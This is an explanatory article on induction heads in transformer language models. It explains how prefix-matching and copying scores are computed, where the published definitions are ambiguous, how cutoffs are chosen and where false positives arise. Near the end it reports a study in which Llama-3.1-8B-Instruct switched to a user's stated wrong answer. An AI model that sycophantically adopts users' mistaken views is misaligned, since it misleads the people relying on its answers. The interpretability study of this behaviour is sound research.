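# Prefix-Matching and Copying Scores as Tests for Induction Heads

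## Attention heads and the induction pattern

An induction head is a part of a transformer language model that continues repeated sequences. If B came after A earlier in a text and A appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic named these heads in 2021. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analysed a two-layer toy model in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and worked out from its parameters how the heads produce this behaviour.

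In larger models, researchers usually find induction heads by testing how each head behaves. They feed the model a random sequence of tokens repeated two or more times, then give every head a prefix-matching score for where it attends and a copying score for which output it promotes. They call a head an induction head if it scores high on both, regardless of the mechanism inside it.

Much of the interest in induction heads comes from their possible role in in-context learning, the tendency of language models to predict better as they process more of a text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads produce most in-context learning in transformers of every size. Their evidence was causal in small models and mostly correlational in large ones.

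### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied). Tokenizers tend to attach a space to the word after it, so " Ralph" may be one token, while "Ralph" without the space, as at the start of a quotation, may split into "R" and "alph".

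At every position, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a component makes a token more probable only by raising its logit relative to the others.

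The residual stream is a long vector that each position carries from input to output. It starts as the embedding of the token at that position, a learned vector that stands for the token. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector into logits.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, which leaves room to store separate pieces of information in separate subspaces. The induction circuit depends on a single position being able to hold "this token is *sat*" in one set of directions and "the token before was *cat*" in another, so that a later component can read either one without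 the other.

A transformer with no layers would go straight from embedding to unembedding, so it could learn at most which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". To use earlier tokens as well, a transformer needs attention heads, which move information from one position to another.

### What an attention head computes

An attention head multiplies $x_i$, the residual stream at position $i$, by a weight matrix $W_Q$ to get a query. It multiplies $x_j$, for each position $j$ up to and including $i$, by another matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of the query and key is the attention score for that pair of positions. A softmax over $j$ turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight.

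A third matrix, $W_V$, turns the stream at each position into a value. The head averages the values according to the attention weights, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the result back into the residual stream at position $i$:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ matter only through their product $W_Q^\top W_K$, the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. $W_O$ and $W_V$ matter only through $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes. Given the attention weights, the OV circuit does the same thing to a source token no matter which position attends to it. Of the two tests for induction heads, prefix matching concerns the QK circuit and copying concerns the OV circuit.

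Attention heads are often 64 or 128 dimensions wide, which is narrow compared with the residual stream they read from. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream independently.

In a model with a single layer of attention, heads read only token embeddings, so apart from the effect of position, a head's attention score for two positions can depend only on the tokens there. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models still use most of their heads for a crude form of copying, in which a head attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raises their logits. The head relies on statistics learned in training about which tokens go together, not on what followed the current token earlier in the text.

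### The rule and the two heads behind it

An induction head follows the text instead. The usual shorthand for its behaviour is

[A][B] … [A] → [B]

where A and B can be any tokens at all. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", heads of this kind promote "sat", and then "on", and so on through the phrase. The rule has a cost where a text does not repeat itself. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the stretch of training in which its induction heads formed. The model had become worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", since "Dursley" had come after both earlier instances of "Mrs".

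No single head can carry out this rule in an ordinary one-layer model. The head has to attend to B because A came just before it, but its attention score depends on the current token and B, and B's embedding contains no information about the token before it. An earlier component has to add that information, and in the two-layer models that component is another attention head.

For example, a model might receive the tokens "cat sat down . cat", with each word as one token. A special marker comes first, as in the models that Elhage and colleagues used. The model has just processed the second "cat" and has to predict the next token.

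In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. This is a matter of position and has nothing to do with what the tokens are. (These models supply position information to the queries and keys only, so it never enters the residual stream.) The head reads the embedding of the token it attends to and writes a transformed copy into the stream one place further on, in a different subspace from the one that holds the local token. Every position now carries a tag for its predecessor:

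| Position | Token | Tag from the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | none of use |
| 2 | cat | preceded by the start marker |
| 3 | sat | preceded by "cat" |
| 4 | down | preceded by "sat" |
| 5 | . | preceded by "down" |
| 6 | cat | preceded by "." |

The induction head is in the second layer. At position 6 it builds its query from the current token, "cat". It builds its keys from the tags, because its $W_K$ matrix reads the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to. The query for "cat" therefore matches the key at position 3, and most of the attention goes to "sat". The earlier "cat" at position 2 gets little attention because its key carries the start marker.

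The OV circuit then reads the local token at position 3, "sat", without using the tag, and writes a vector into the stream at position 6. The unembedding converts this vector into a higher logit for "sat". What the head writes therefore depends chiefly on the identity of the attended token, which has almost no effect on whether the head attends to it.

When the current token has not occurred before, no key matches, so the head attends to the start marker. The value vector there is small, so the head's output is close to zero.

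Elhage and colleagues use the term K-composition for this arrangement, in which a later head forms its keys from an earlier head's output. In Q-composition the earlier output goes into the queries, and in V-composition it goes into the values. K- and Q-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves.

To test whether a shifted key is necessary, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head blends the key at a position with the key from the position before, in a proportion learned during training. With this change, even a one-layer model showed the jump in in-context learning that otherwise takes two layers. This suggests that one-layer models normally don't show the jump because their heads lack information about the preceding token when matching.

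### Reading the circuit from the weights

Elhage and colleagues could support the account above with more than attention patterns because their model had only attention layers. Once the attention weights are fixed, everything between tokens and logits in such a model is linear, apart from a normalisation step that mostly amounts to a rescaling. The logits are then a sum of separate paths, each a product of known matrices. The researchers also used ablation, removing terms and measuring the loss in performance, to check that paths through the OV circuits of two heads in a row contributed little. That left the direct path from embedding to unembedding and one term for each head.

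The attention scores of a second-layer head break up in the same way. For an induction head the term of interest runs from the token before the source position, through the previous-token head, into the key. If $e_a$ is the embedding of the current token and $e_b$ the embedding of the token before the source, its contribution to the score is

$$e_a^\top \, W_Q^\top W_K \, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} \, e_b$$

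where $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ is the previous-token head's combined output and value matrix. Working this out for every pair of tokens gives an enormous table with one row and one column per vocabulary item. If the theory is right, the contribution should be high where $a$ and $b$ are the same token. The table for the OV circuit, which relates attended tokens to output logits, should likewise show each token raising its own logit.

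Elhage and colleagues summarised the matching and copying tables, which have billions of entries, by the share of their eigenvalues that are positive. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, whereas a matrix that matches or copies should have far more positive ones. When the researchers plotted the heads on both measures, all the induction heads fell in the extreme corner where both tables are strongly positive.

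The eigenvalues were a real test, even though Elhage and colleagues had first noticed these heads because of their unusually strong K-composition. Strong composition only means that one head reads what the other wrote, which gives no reason for the resulting matrix to match identical tokens. But the eigenvalues only summarize the matrix, and Elhage and colleagues point out that a matrix can have all positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

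A later correction changed the diagram of which heads compose with which. Because of a bug in the group's software, the original formula had detected the link between the previous-token head and the induction head but filtered out other links. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head circuit is therefore the minimal version of what some of the heads do, even in the toy model.

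Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a similar structure in a comment published with the 2022 paper. In his group's two-layer models, the previous-token head copies token information into a new subspace, and the induction head's QK matrix maps that information back to the usual token embedding for comparison.

### Why measurement replaced the weights

Ordinary language models put a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, after each attention layer. An MLP multiplies the stream at a position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream. No fixed matrix can replace the nonlinear step, so a path through an MLP cannot be multiplied out as the two-head path can. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many heads interact with them, so less than a third of the parameters can be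 analysed without them.

The problem is worse in larger models. The largest model that Olsson and colleagues studied had 13 billion parameters and 40 layers of 40 heads each, for a total of 1,600 heads, compared with 24 in their two-layer models. A head in its twenty-first layer has 800 heads and twenty MLPs in the layers below it, and any of them may have shaped the vectors that the head compares.

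"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) redefined induction heads by their behaviour alone, without reference to mechanism. It describes the 2021 usage as vague, since the earlier work had found "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together" and named the heads in which they occurred. Under the 2022 definition, an induction head is any head that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. Random sequences rule out cruder copying heads, which rely on learned statistics about which tokens tend to follow others. The test also runs the same way on a two-layer model as on a forty-layer one.

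Olsson and colleagues meant to show that heads picked out by behaviour coincide with the circuit known from small models. In small attention-only models, their scores correlated well with measures taken from the weights. They also computed one of these measures for small models with MLP layers. It measures how strongly the weights make a head match the current token against the tags from previous-token heads, but omits whatever reaches the head through an MLP. They wrote that they were unable to reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers, which is where they needed the behavioural definition.

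Saanum (2025) still introduces an induction head by where it typically attends, and Anthropic researchers in the Transformer Circuits Thread still find an induction score useful, though it misses heads that match on something looser than identical tokens. A high score in a large model shows that a head behaves like the toy model's heads on repeated random text. It may not show that the head relies on the same mechanism, in which an earlier head tags each token with its predecessor and a later head matches against those tags.

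## How the prefix-matching score is computed

The prefix-matching score is the share of a head's attention, from 0 to 1, that goes to the token right after an earlier occurrence of the current token. The input is a sequence of repeated random tokens.

Olsson and colleagues draw 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common. They write this sequence four times in a row and put a start-of-sequence token in front, so the model receives 101 tokens. They then average each head's attention weights from a token back to its targets in the earlier repeats. They do this for 10 random sequences and average the results.

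One pass through the model per sequence gives scores for all the heads. The test therefore takes so little compute that Olsson and colleagues could run it on 200 snapshots of each of their twelve small models and on 14 or 15 snapshots of each of six larger ones. They ablated individual heads, which takes far more compute, only in the small models.

Olsson and colleagues note that without the start token, some heads that did prefix matching on real text would get anomalously low scores on the test sequences. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that the heads then have no start marker to attend to when nothing matches.

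### Why the tokens are random

Olsson and colleagues chose random tokens to rule out crude copying heads, which rely on associations learned in training. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) gives the same reason and adds that random tokens make the comparison with people easier, because psychologists test human recall with lists of random words.

Random tokens also give each query a clear target. If a researcher draws 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance that any of the 300 possible pairs match is about 0.6%. For 50 tokens it is about 2.4%. In real prose, a word like "the" appears many times earlier, followed by different words, so the query would have no single right place to attend.

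The drawback is that models almost never see such text in training, so the LessWrong post *Some common confusion about induction heads* describes the test sequences as out-of-distribution. The type of random tokens can also change the result. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) tested SpiritLM, a model that processes both text and speech tokens, with random text, random speech and a mixture of the two. Broadly the same heads stood out each time, but their scores varied with the input.

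### Two copies and a worked example

Many later researchers use two copies of the sequence instead of four, which makes the formula simpler. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define the score for a sequence of $N$ tokens shown twice as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{i=N+1}^{2N-1} A_{i,\,i-N+1}$$

where $A_{i,j}$ is the head's attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. The sum runs over the second copy. The token at position $i$ first appeared $N$ places earlier, at $i-N$, and the token that followed it then is one place further on, at $i-N+1$.

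Suppose the sequence is "fig oak tin jam rug" ($N = 5$) and the model receives it twice after a start token. The table gives made-up attention weights for one head. Each row is a position in the second copy, and the weights in a row add up to 1. Bold marks the target, and blank cells are later positions, which the head cannot attend to.

| Attending from | start | 1 fig | 2 oak | 3 tin | 4 jam | 5 rug | 6 fig | 7 oak | 8 tin | 9 jam | 10 rug |
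|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 fig | 0.1 | 0 | **0.8** | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | | | |
| 7 oak | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | **0.6** | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| 8 tin | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.9** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| 9 jam | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.5** | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| 10 rug | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | **0.3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula uses positions 6 to 9, so the score is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.70.

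Position 10 is an awkward case because the first "rug" ended the first copy, so the token after it is the "fig" that opens the second copy. Bajaj and colleagues leave this position out. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2026) includes it and divides by $N$, which would give the same head 3.1 / 5 = 0.62. The difference hardly matters with 50 tokens or more.

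The targets in the table lie on a diagonal, each four places back from the query. In general they are $N-1$ places back. Choi, Asif and colleagues (2023), in *FlexModel*, computed the score this way when they looked for induction heads in LLaMA-2-70B. They gave the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice and averaged each head's attention to the position 49 tokens back. The highest scores were in the middle layers.

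### The wording of the published definition

The 2022 definition of prefix matching describes two different tokens, so a test built from it alone could measure the wrong thing. Olsson and colleagues write that a prefix-matching head attends to "previous tokens that were followed by the current and/or recent tokens", then explain that this is "the token which induction would suggest comes next". In the example, when the model reaches the second "oak", the first description fits "fig", which came just before the earlier "oak", but induction predicts "tin", which came just after it.

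The appendix has the same problem, since it describes the targets as the tokens that "preceded the same token in earlier repeats". The appendix also gives a third description, in which the head attends to "previous instances of the present token", which would be the first "oak".

Part of this came from a correction recorded in the article's change log. The definition published in March 2022 referred to tokens "preceded by the current token", which was correct because "tin" is preceded by "oak". In September 2022 Olsson and colleagues listed that phrase as an error in two places and replaced it with wording that reverses the order.

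Olsson and colleagues almost certainly meant that the head attends to the token after the earlier match, not the one before it. Elsewhere in the article they describe the induction head as finding "tokens preceded by the present token". Tom Lieberum, who applied the criterion to public models, wrote in a comment published with the article that in a sequence A B … A, the head attends to the earlier B when it reads the last A. The scores' correlation with the weights in small models also supports this reading, because a head that matches against previous-token tags attends to the token after the match.

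Another reason is that a head attending to the first "oak" can't copy "tin" from that position. A position in a transformer can only receive information from itself and earlier positions, and "tin" comes later. In a random sequence, the model also has no way to predict "tin" from the earlier tokens.

The confusing wording has spread anyway. A teaching page from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, describes the head as attending to tokens "followed by the current one". *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), a study of how models change during training, defines the score as the attention from the second A back to the first A, and credits this definition to the 2022 paper. If its code matches this description, the study measures something else under the same name. The example head, which scores 0.70 on the intended measure, would score 0 on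 this one, while a head that only attends to earlier copies of the current token would score very high.

### Adding up attention over four repeats

With two copies, every query has one target. With four copies, a token has one target in the second copy, two in the third and three in the fourth. Olsson and colleagues describe their score as the average of "all attention pattern entries" from tokens to their targets, which, taken literally, would make a high score impossible with four copies.

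The paper does not include this calculation, but the arithmetic is short. Each of the 25 tokens has 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 target entries across the last three copies, which makes 150 entries in total. There are only 75 queries, and each has one unit of attention to give out. Even a perfect head, which never attends to anything but a target, would therefore average

$$\frac{75}{150} = 0.5$$

With $R$ copies the limit is $2/R$, so it is 1 for two copies and falls as the number of copies grows.

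Olsson and colleagues report scores as high as 0.94, so they can't have averaged over every entry. The natural fix is to add up a query's attention to all its targets first, and only then average over queries:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{i \in Q} \; \sum_{j \in T(i)} A_{i,j}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of positions from the second copy onwards, and $T(i)$ is the set of positions that come right after an earlier copy of the token at $i$. A head that attends only to positions in $T(i)$ scores 1, however it divides its attention among them. Counting only one of these positions per query, such as the most recent, could also give a score of 0.94, but it would lower the score of a head that spreads its attention over several correct positions.

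The same issue comes up in Crosbie and Shutova's *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). They show the model 50 random tokens four times, leave out the 4% most common and least common tokens, and average over five sequences. They report scores of up to 0.98 in Llama-3-8B. They too describe averaging the attention from each token to the tokens that followed it in earlier repeats, so they must also have combined those targets somehow.

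With four copies, averaging over entries gives every head exactly half the score that summing first would give. A cutoff of 0.3 under averaging is therefore equivalent to 0.6 under summing first, which matters when borrowing a threshold from another paper.

### Sequence length and other variants

Researchers usually repeat a sequence of about 50 tokens. Aoyama and colleagues take this length from TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, and shorten the sequence when a model's context is too small to hold two copies. Bajaj and colleagues use 1,000 common tokens. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a 50-token sequence and averages over four random seeds.

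The length of the test sequence affects the score even if the head matches equally well. Suppose the dot product for the target exceeds the one for every other position by 5. After the softmax, the target's weight is $e^5/(e^5 + n)$, where $n$ is the number of other positions. With two copies of 50 tokens, $n$ is about 75 on average and the target's weight is 0.66. With two copies of 1,000 tokens, $n$ is about 1,500 and the weight drops to 0.09. This case is idealised, since real heads can also attend to the start token, but it shows why scores from tests of different lengths are hard to compare.

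Very short sequences cause the opposite problem. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.014 on two copies of 50 tokens, which is close enough to zero to ignore. But Aoyama and colleagues trained some models with a context of only four tokens, which fits two copies of a two-token sequence. The same head would score (1/3 + 1/4) / 2 = 0.29 there, so they work out separately what counts as random attention.

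Some variants change the target on purpose. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of GPT-2 small, measures attention to the token after the first occurrence of the current token. This is the standard score when there are two copies, but with more than two it would miss a head that attends to the most recent copy. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) splits the measure into a next-token matching score, which it compares with how well a head copies single tokens, and a last-token matching score, which it compares with how well the head copies concepts. In each model studied, a few heads seemed to do both.

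### Choosing a threshold

The scores form a continuum, so researchers have to choose a cutoff above which a head counts as an induction head. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge this but say that a clear subset of heads shows both prefix matching and copying far more than expected by chance. They also found that the distribution of scores was sharper in their small models than in their large ones. The cutoff is therefore harder to choose in large models, where researchers rely on it most.

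Many studies avoid a cutoff by ranking the heads. Crosbie and Shutova ablate the top 1% and the top 3%, or about 10 and 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B. About 3% of that model's heads score 0.3 or more. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) averages scores over 40 random sequences, counts the $k$ highest-scoring heads as induction heads, and compares them with random heads from the same layers. Bajaj and colleagues ablate from 1 to 300 heads in order of score.

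Ranking heads by score works well for testing whether high-scoring heads matter more than others, but it is a poor way to decide whether a particular head is an induction head, because even a model with no induction heads has a top 3%.

A fixed cutoff can give a much smaller group. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) sets thresholds for both prefix matching and copying, and only 7 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct exceed both. Bajaj and colleagues ablated up to 300 heads in a model of the same name and called all of them induction heads. The copying requirement explains some of the gap, but because both papers use the term "induction heads", readers might not guess that one group could be forty times the size of the other.

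| Study | Random input | Sequences averaged | How the researchers choose heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 tokens, four times | 10 | treat the scores as a continuum |
| Crosbie and Shutova | 50 tokens, four times | 5 | top 1% and top 3% |
| *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* | 50 tokens, twice | 40 | top $k$ |
| *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* | repeated random tokens | 30 | cutoffs on both scores |

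Because Aoyama and colleagues wanted to know when induction heads appear in training, they did not need a cutoff. They tracked the highest prefix-matching score in the model across training checkpoints, fitted a piecewise linear function to the curve, and took the first breakpoint as the moment of emergence.

Crosbie and Shutova use only the prefix-matching score, arguing that a high score specifically indicates induction heads, whereas less relevant heads often copy well too. They explain in a footnote that they mean "behavioral induction heads" and use the score as a proxy, because only a mechanistic check can establish that a head is a true induction head.

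### Heads that attend a fixed distance back

A head can get a perfect prefix-matching score without matching any tokens if the repeated sequence always has the same length. For example, if the model always sees a 50-token sequence twice, the target is 49 places back every time, so a head that attended 49 places back regardless of the tokens would score perfectly.

Some heads do attend by position, such as previous-token heads. But there seems to be no documented case of this false positive, in which a head in a pretrained language model passes the prefix-matching test by attending a fixed distance back. A head that attends exactly 49 places back would also have no obvious use in ordinary text.

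The nearest documented case comes from small transformers trained on an artificial task. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, gave them sequences in which a trigger token appears twice, and the model has to output the token that followed the first trigger. In the training data, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger, $\ell$, always equalled the number between the first pair (the trigger and the token after it) and the second trigger. The model could therefore find the answer either by looking for the token after the earlier trigger, as an induction head does, or by working out its position from the sequence length alone.

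The solution the model learned depended on how much $\ell$ varied. When $\ell$ was always 3, the second trigger was always at position 9 and the answer at position 5, and the trained model had a strong link from position 9 to position 5 and a weaker induction component. When $\ell$ ranged from 3 to 8, the model had weaker positional links spread over several pairs of positions, while the induction component stayed as strong as before.

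Kawata and colleagues express this balance as a ratio. If $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with gap $\ell$, then

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell \; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell \; q_\ell/\ell}$$

The numerator of $R$ is the strength of the strongest positional link, which only sequences with that gap reinforce, and the denominator is the strength of the induction component, which every sequence reinforces. $R$ is 1 with a single gap and, by direct calculation, about 0.27 with gaps spread evenly from 3 to 8. For a simplified one-layer transformer, they proved that the model learns to generalise when $R$ is below one threshold and fails on some sequences when $R$ is above another. Both thresholds shrink in proportion to the number of different trigger tokens, because the induction component's strength is divided among them.

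To tell the two solutions apart, Kawata and colleagues tested the models on sequences with unequal gaps, where the positional shortcut leads to the wrong token. Models trained on more varied gaps did better and made fewer of the errors expected from the shortcut. A three-layer transformer with MLPs and ordinary training showed the same trend, though the change was less sharp. These results show that training can produce positional attention that looks like induction when the spacing is constant. The study did not compute prefix-matching scores, so it leaves open whether such attention would score highly on the test. The distance between repeats varies widely in natural text, which by the same reasoning should favour real matching.

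Changing the length of the repeated sequence works for the prefix-matching test too. A head that matches tokens will still attend to the target at its new distance, while a head that attends a fixed distance back will miss it. The new length needs some care when there are more than two copies, as the idealised scores below show. These scores are calculated rather than measured, with attention summed over targets.

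| Test input | Head that matches tokens | Head that always attends 49 back |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens, twice | 1 | 1 |
| 25 tokens, four times | 1 | 0.67 |
| 37 tokens, twice | 1 | 0 |

Switching from 50 tokens to the original 25-token design would not expose the second head, which attends 49 places back. In the third and fourth copies of a 25-token sequence, one of the correct targets is also 49 places back, so the head gets the maximum score on two thirds of the queries. With a 37-token sequence shown twice, the target is 36 places back and the head scores zero.

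An experiment by Bajaj and colleagues gives some indirect evidence that high-scoring heads in real models don't simply attend a fixed distance back. They ranked heads on two copies of a 1,000-token sequence, where the target is 999 places back. They then gave the models 500 random words followed by a repeat of one from the middle, so the word that had originally followed it was only 249 places back. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probability of that word was 0.0042 with the top-ranked head ablated and 0.0002 with the top hundred ablated. Ablating random heads usually raised the probability instead. Heads that always attended 999 places back could not have helped in the second test, so at least some of the hundred must be able to attend at other distances. Any single head in the group could still be a false positive unless it is tested at more than one length.

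## How the copying score is computed

The copying score measures how much a head raises the logit of the token it attends to, compared with the logits of other tokens. It runs from −1 to 1. The prefix-matching score measures only where the head attends, and a head that attends to the right token could raise that token's logit, lower it, or write something unrelated.

### Direct logit attribution

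The score depends on direct logit attribution, a way of working out what one component contributes to the model's prediction. The final residual stream is a sum, and multiplying a sum by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives the same result as multiplying each part and then adding up. Every head therefore has its own share of the logits:

$$\ell_i = W_U W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

The vector $\ell_i$ has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The entry for "oak" is the amount that the head adds directly to the logit of "oak" at position $i$. The sum of these amounts over all components gives the model's logits, apart from the rescaling in the final normalisation step.

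Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so Olsson and colleagues subtract the mean logit from each entry. A positive value then means that the head gives that token a higher logit than average.

Direct logit attribution leaves out anything that later layers do in response to the head's output, but like the prefix-matching test, it needs only one pass through the model to score all the heads.

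### The procedure

Olsson and colleagues draw 25 random tokens, again excluding the most and least common, but this time they do not repeat the sequence. They compute each head's direct contribution to the logits and subtract the mean. Then they apply a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, so that only raised logits count. (Their article did not mention the ReLU until a correction in September 2022.) Next they divide the attended token's rise by the rise of all the tokens in the sample. Finally, they rescale this ratio and average it over 10 sequences.

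Suppose the model receives "fig oak tin jam rug" and a head at the last position attends to "oak". The contributions below are made up, and the mean covers only these five tokens.

| | fig | oak | tin | jam | rug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution to the logit | 0 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| After subtracting the mean, which is 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| After the ReLU | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

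The head raises "oak", the attended token, by 2 and all the tokens together by 3, so "oak" gets two thirds of the total rise. Using this share directly as the score would not fit the range that Olsson and colleagues give.

### Reconstructing the formula

Olsson and colleagues write that the ratio is 0 when a head raises only the logits of other tokens and 0.5 when it raises only the logit of the attended token. If the ratio were simply the attended token's share of the total increase, it would be 1 in the second case. Their article gives no formula or code for the score, so readers have to guess the formula from the range.

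One formula that fits counts the attended token's rise twice in the denominator. If $a$ is the attended token's rise and $T$ is the total rise, including $a$, then

$$r = \frac{a}{a + T}, \qquad \text{score} = 4r - 1$$

When the head raises only the attended token, $T = a$ and $r = 0.5$. In the example, $r = 2/5$ and the score is 0.6.

This formula is a reconstruction, and at least one other has the same range. The alternative divides $a$ by the total size of all the changes, both rises and falls. Rises and falls have equal totals once the mean is zero, so this ratio is $a/2T$, which also can't exceed 0.5. The example would then have a ratio of 2/6 and a score of 0.33. The alternative fits the description less well, because the ReLU has already removed the falls.

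The table shows how the attended token's share of the total rise, $a/T$, translates into a score under each formula.

| Share of the total rise | Score with $a/(a+T)$ | Score with $a/2T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | −1 |
| 4% (no preference among 25 tokens) | −0.85 | −0.92 |
| 20% | −0.33 | −0.60 |
| 33% | 0 | −0.33 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Under either formula, a negative score does not necessarily mean that the head suppresses the attended token. A head that gives the attended token only its chance share of the total rise scores close to −1. A head that gives it 20% of the total rise, five times the chance share, still has a negative score.

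For copying, the 2022 definition of an induction head requires only that the head's output increase the logit of the attended token. A head can meet this requirement and still have a negative copying score, so a cutoff of zero is stricter than the definition.

The description also doesn't specify which token counts as "attended" when a head spreads its attention over several. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses the token with the largest attention weight. The paper scores all 4,608 heads of OPT-66B, an openly available model with 66 billion parameters, and includes pseudo-code for its version of the score.

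Their version doesn't show what the original formula was. It compares the attended token only with tokens that the head could attend to from that position, and it leaves the result as a share between 0 and 1. It also applies a softmax before subtracting the mean, which exaggerates large differences. The head in the example, with a share of 0.67, would get 0.93. Copying scores are thus no more comparable across papers than prefix-matching scores are.

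### What the score leaves out

The original score measures how selectively a head copies, regardless of how strongly it affects the prediction. If all of a head's contributions were a thousand times smaller, the ratio would be the same, so a head that raises "oak" by 0.002 can score as high as one that raises it by 2. Promoting related tokens doesn't count as copying, so a head that promotes the attended word's translation would score low.

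The copying score also omits effects through later layers, and this omission matters more in larger models. In the small attention-only models that Olsson and colleagues trained, induction heads form in the last layer. Only the unembedding follows them, so all of their effect is direct. In the 24-layer and 40-layer models, most induction heads form in the first half of the network, so at least 12 or 20 later layers, respectively, can process these heads' output before the model makes its prediction.

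*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* shows how large such indirect effects can be. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice questions it could answer correctly, then stated a wrong answer as the user's opinion and kept the cases where the model switched to it. They identified ten heads in the first half of the network that carry the user's opinion to the end of the prompt. When they replaced the outputs of the top four with outputs from a run without the opinion, the model agreed with the wrong answer in only 13.5% of these cases, down from 100%.

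All ten heads score about zero on the study's copying measure. The researchers also passed the residual stream at these layers through the unembedding, and the results for the four possible answers were close to chance. The heads seem to write a pointer to the user's preferred answer, and heads in later layers seem to use that pointer to retrieve the answer. Although these ten are not induction heads, an induction head in an early layer could in principle work through later layers in the same way, and the copying score would not detect it.

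Removing one of the original induction heads from a six-layer model with MLPs had the opposite effect on in-context learning from removing the others. Olsson and colleagues don't know why. The head may act through later components, and the two scores would not reveal such an effect.

#### Copying on a sequence without repeats

An induction head is defined by its behaviour on a repeated sequence, but the copying score comes from a sequence with no repeats. Since the head has nothing to match there, the test measures what it writes when it attends to tokens that would normally get little of its attention.

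Testing a head on a list without repeats is reasonable if the OV circuit treats a token the same way wherever it appears, as it does in the two-layer toy model. In a deep model, the vector at a position also contains what earlier layers added, which can differ between a token in a repeated sequence and one in a list without repeats. So a head might copy better or worse in the test than it does after a real match.

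Olsson and colleagues also left out the start token by mistake, so induction heads with no match had to attend to the random tokens instead. The researchers say that a start token would have been better but give no corrected scores.

The pseudo-code that Bansal and colleagues published may test the heads under conditions even further from normal use. Their prefix-matching algorithm runs the whole model on the test sequence, but their copying algorithm, as written, feeds the sequence directly into each head. If their actual code does the same, a head in layer 40 received inputs that it never gets when the whole model runs.

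Because the two scores come from different inputs, a head can pass both tests without copying from a matched position. Tom Lieberum's version of the criterion avoids this problem by checking the attention and the rise in the logit at the same position of a repeated sequence.

### Anti-copying heads

Because of the ReLU, the score cannot show suppression. A head that lowers the attended token's logit by 5 gets −1, the same score as a head that leaves the logit exactly at the average.

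In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues (2022) found a small number of heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. They call them "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and list them as an open question. These heads may well make the token that induction would predict less likely, as the name suggests, but a head that matches prefixes and then writes something unrelated would also have a negative copying score.

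Later work on GPT-2 small makes real suppression more plausible. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied a head near the end of that model. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit.

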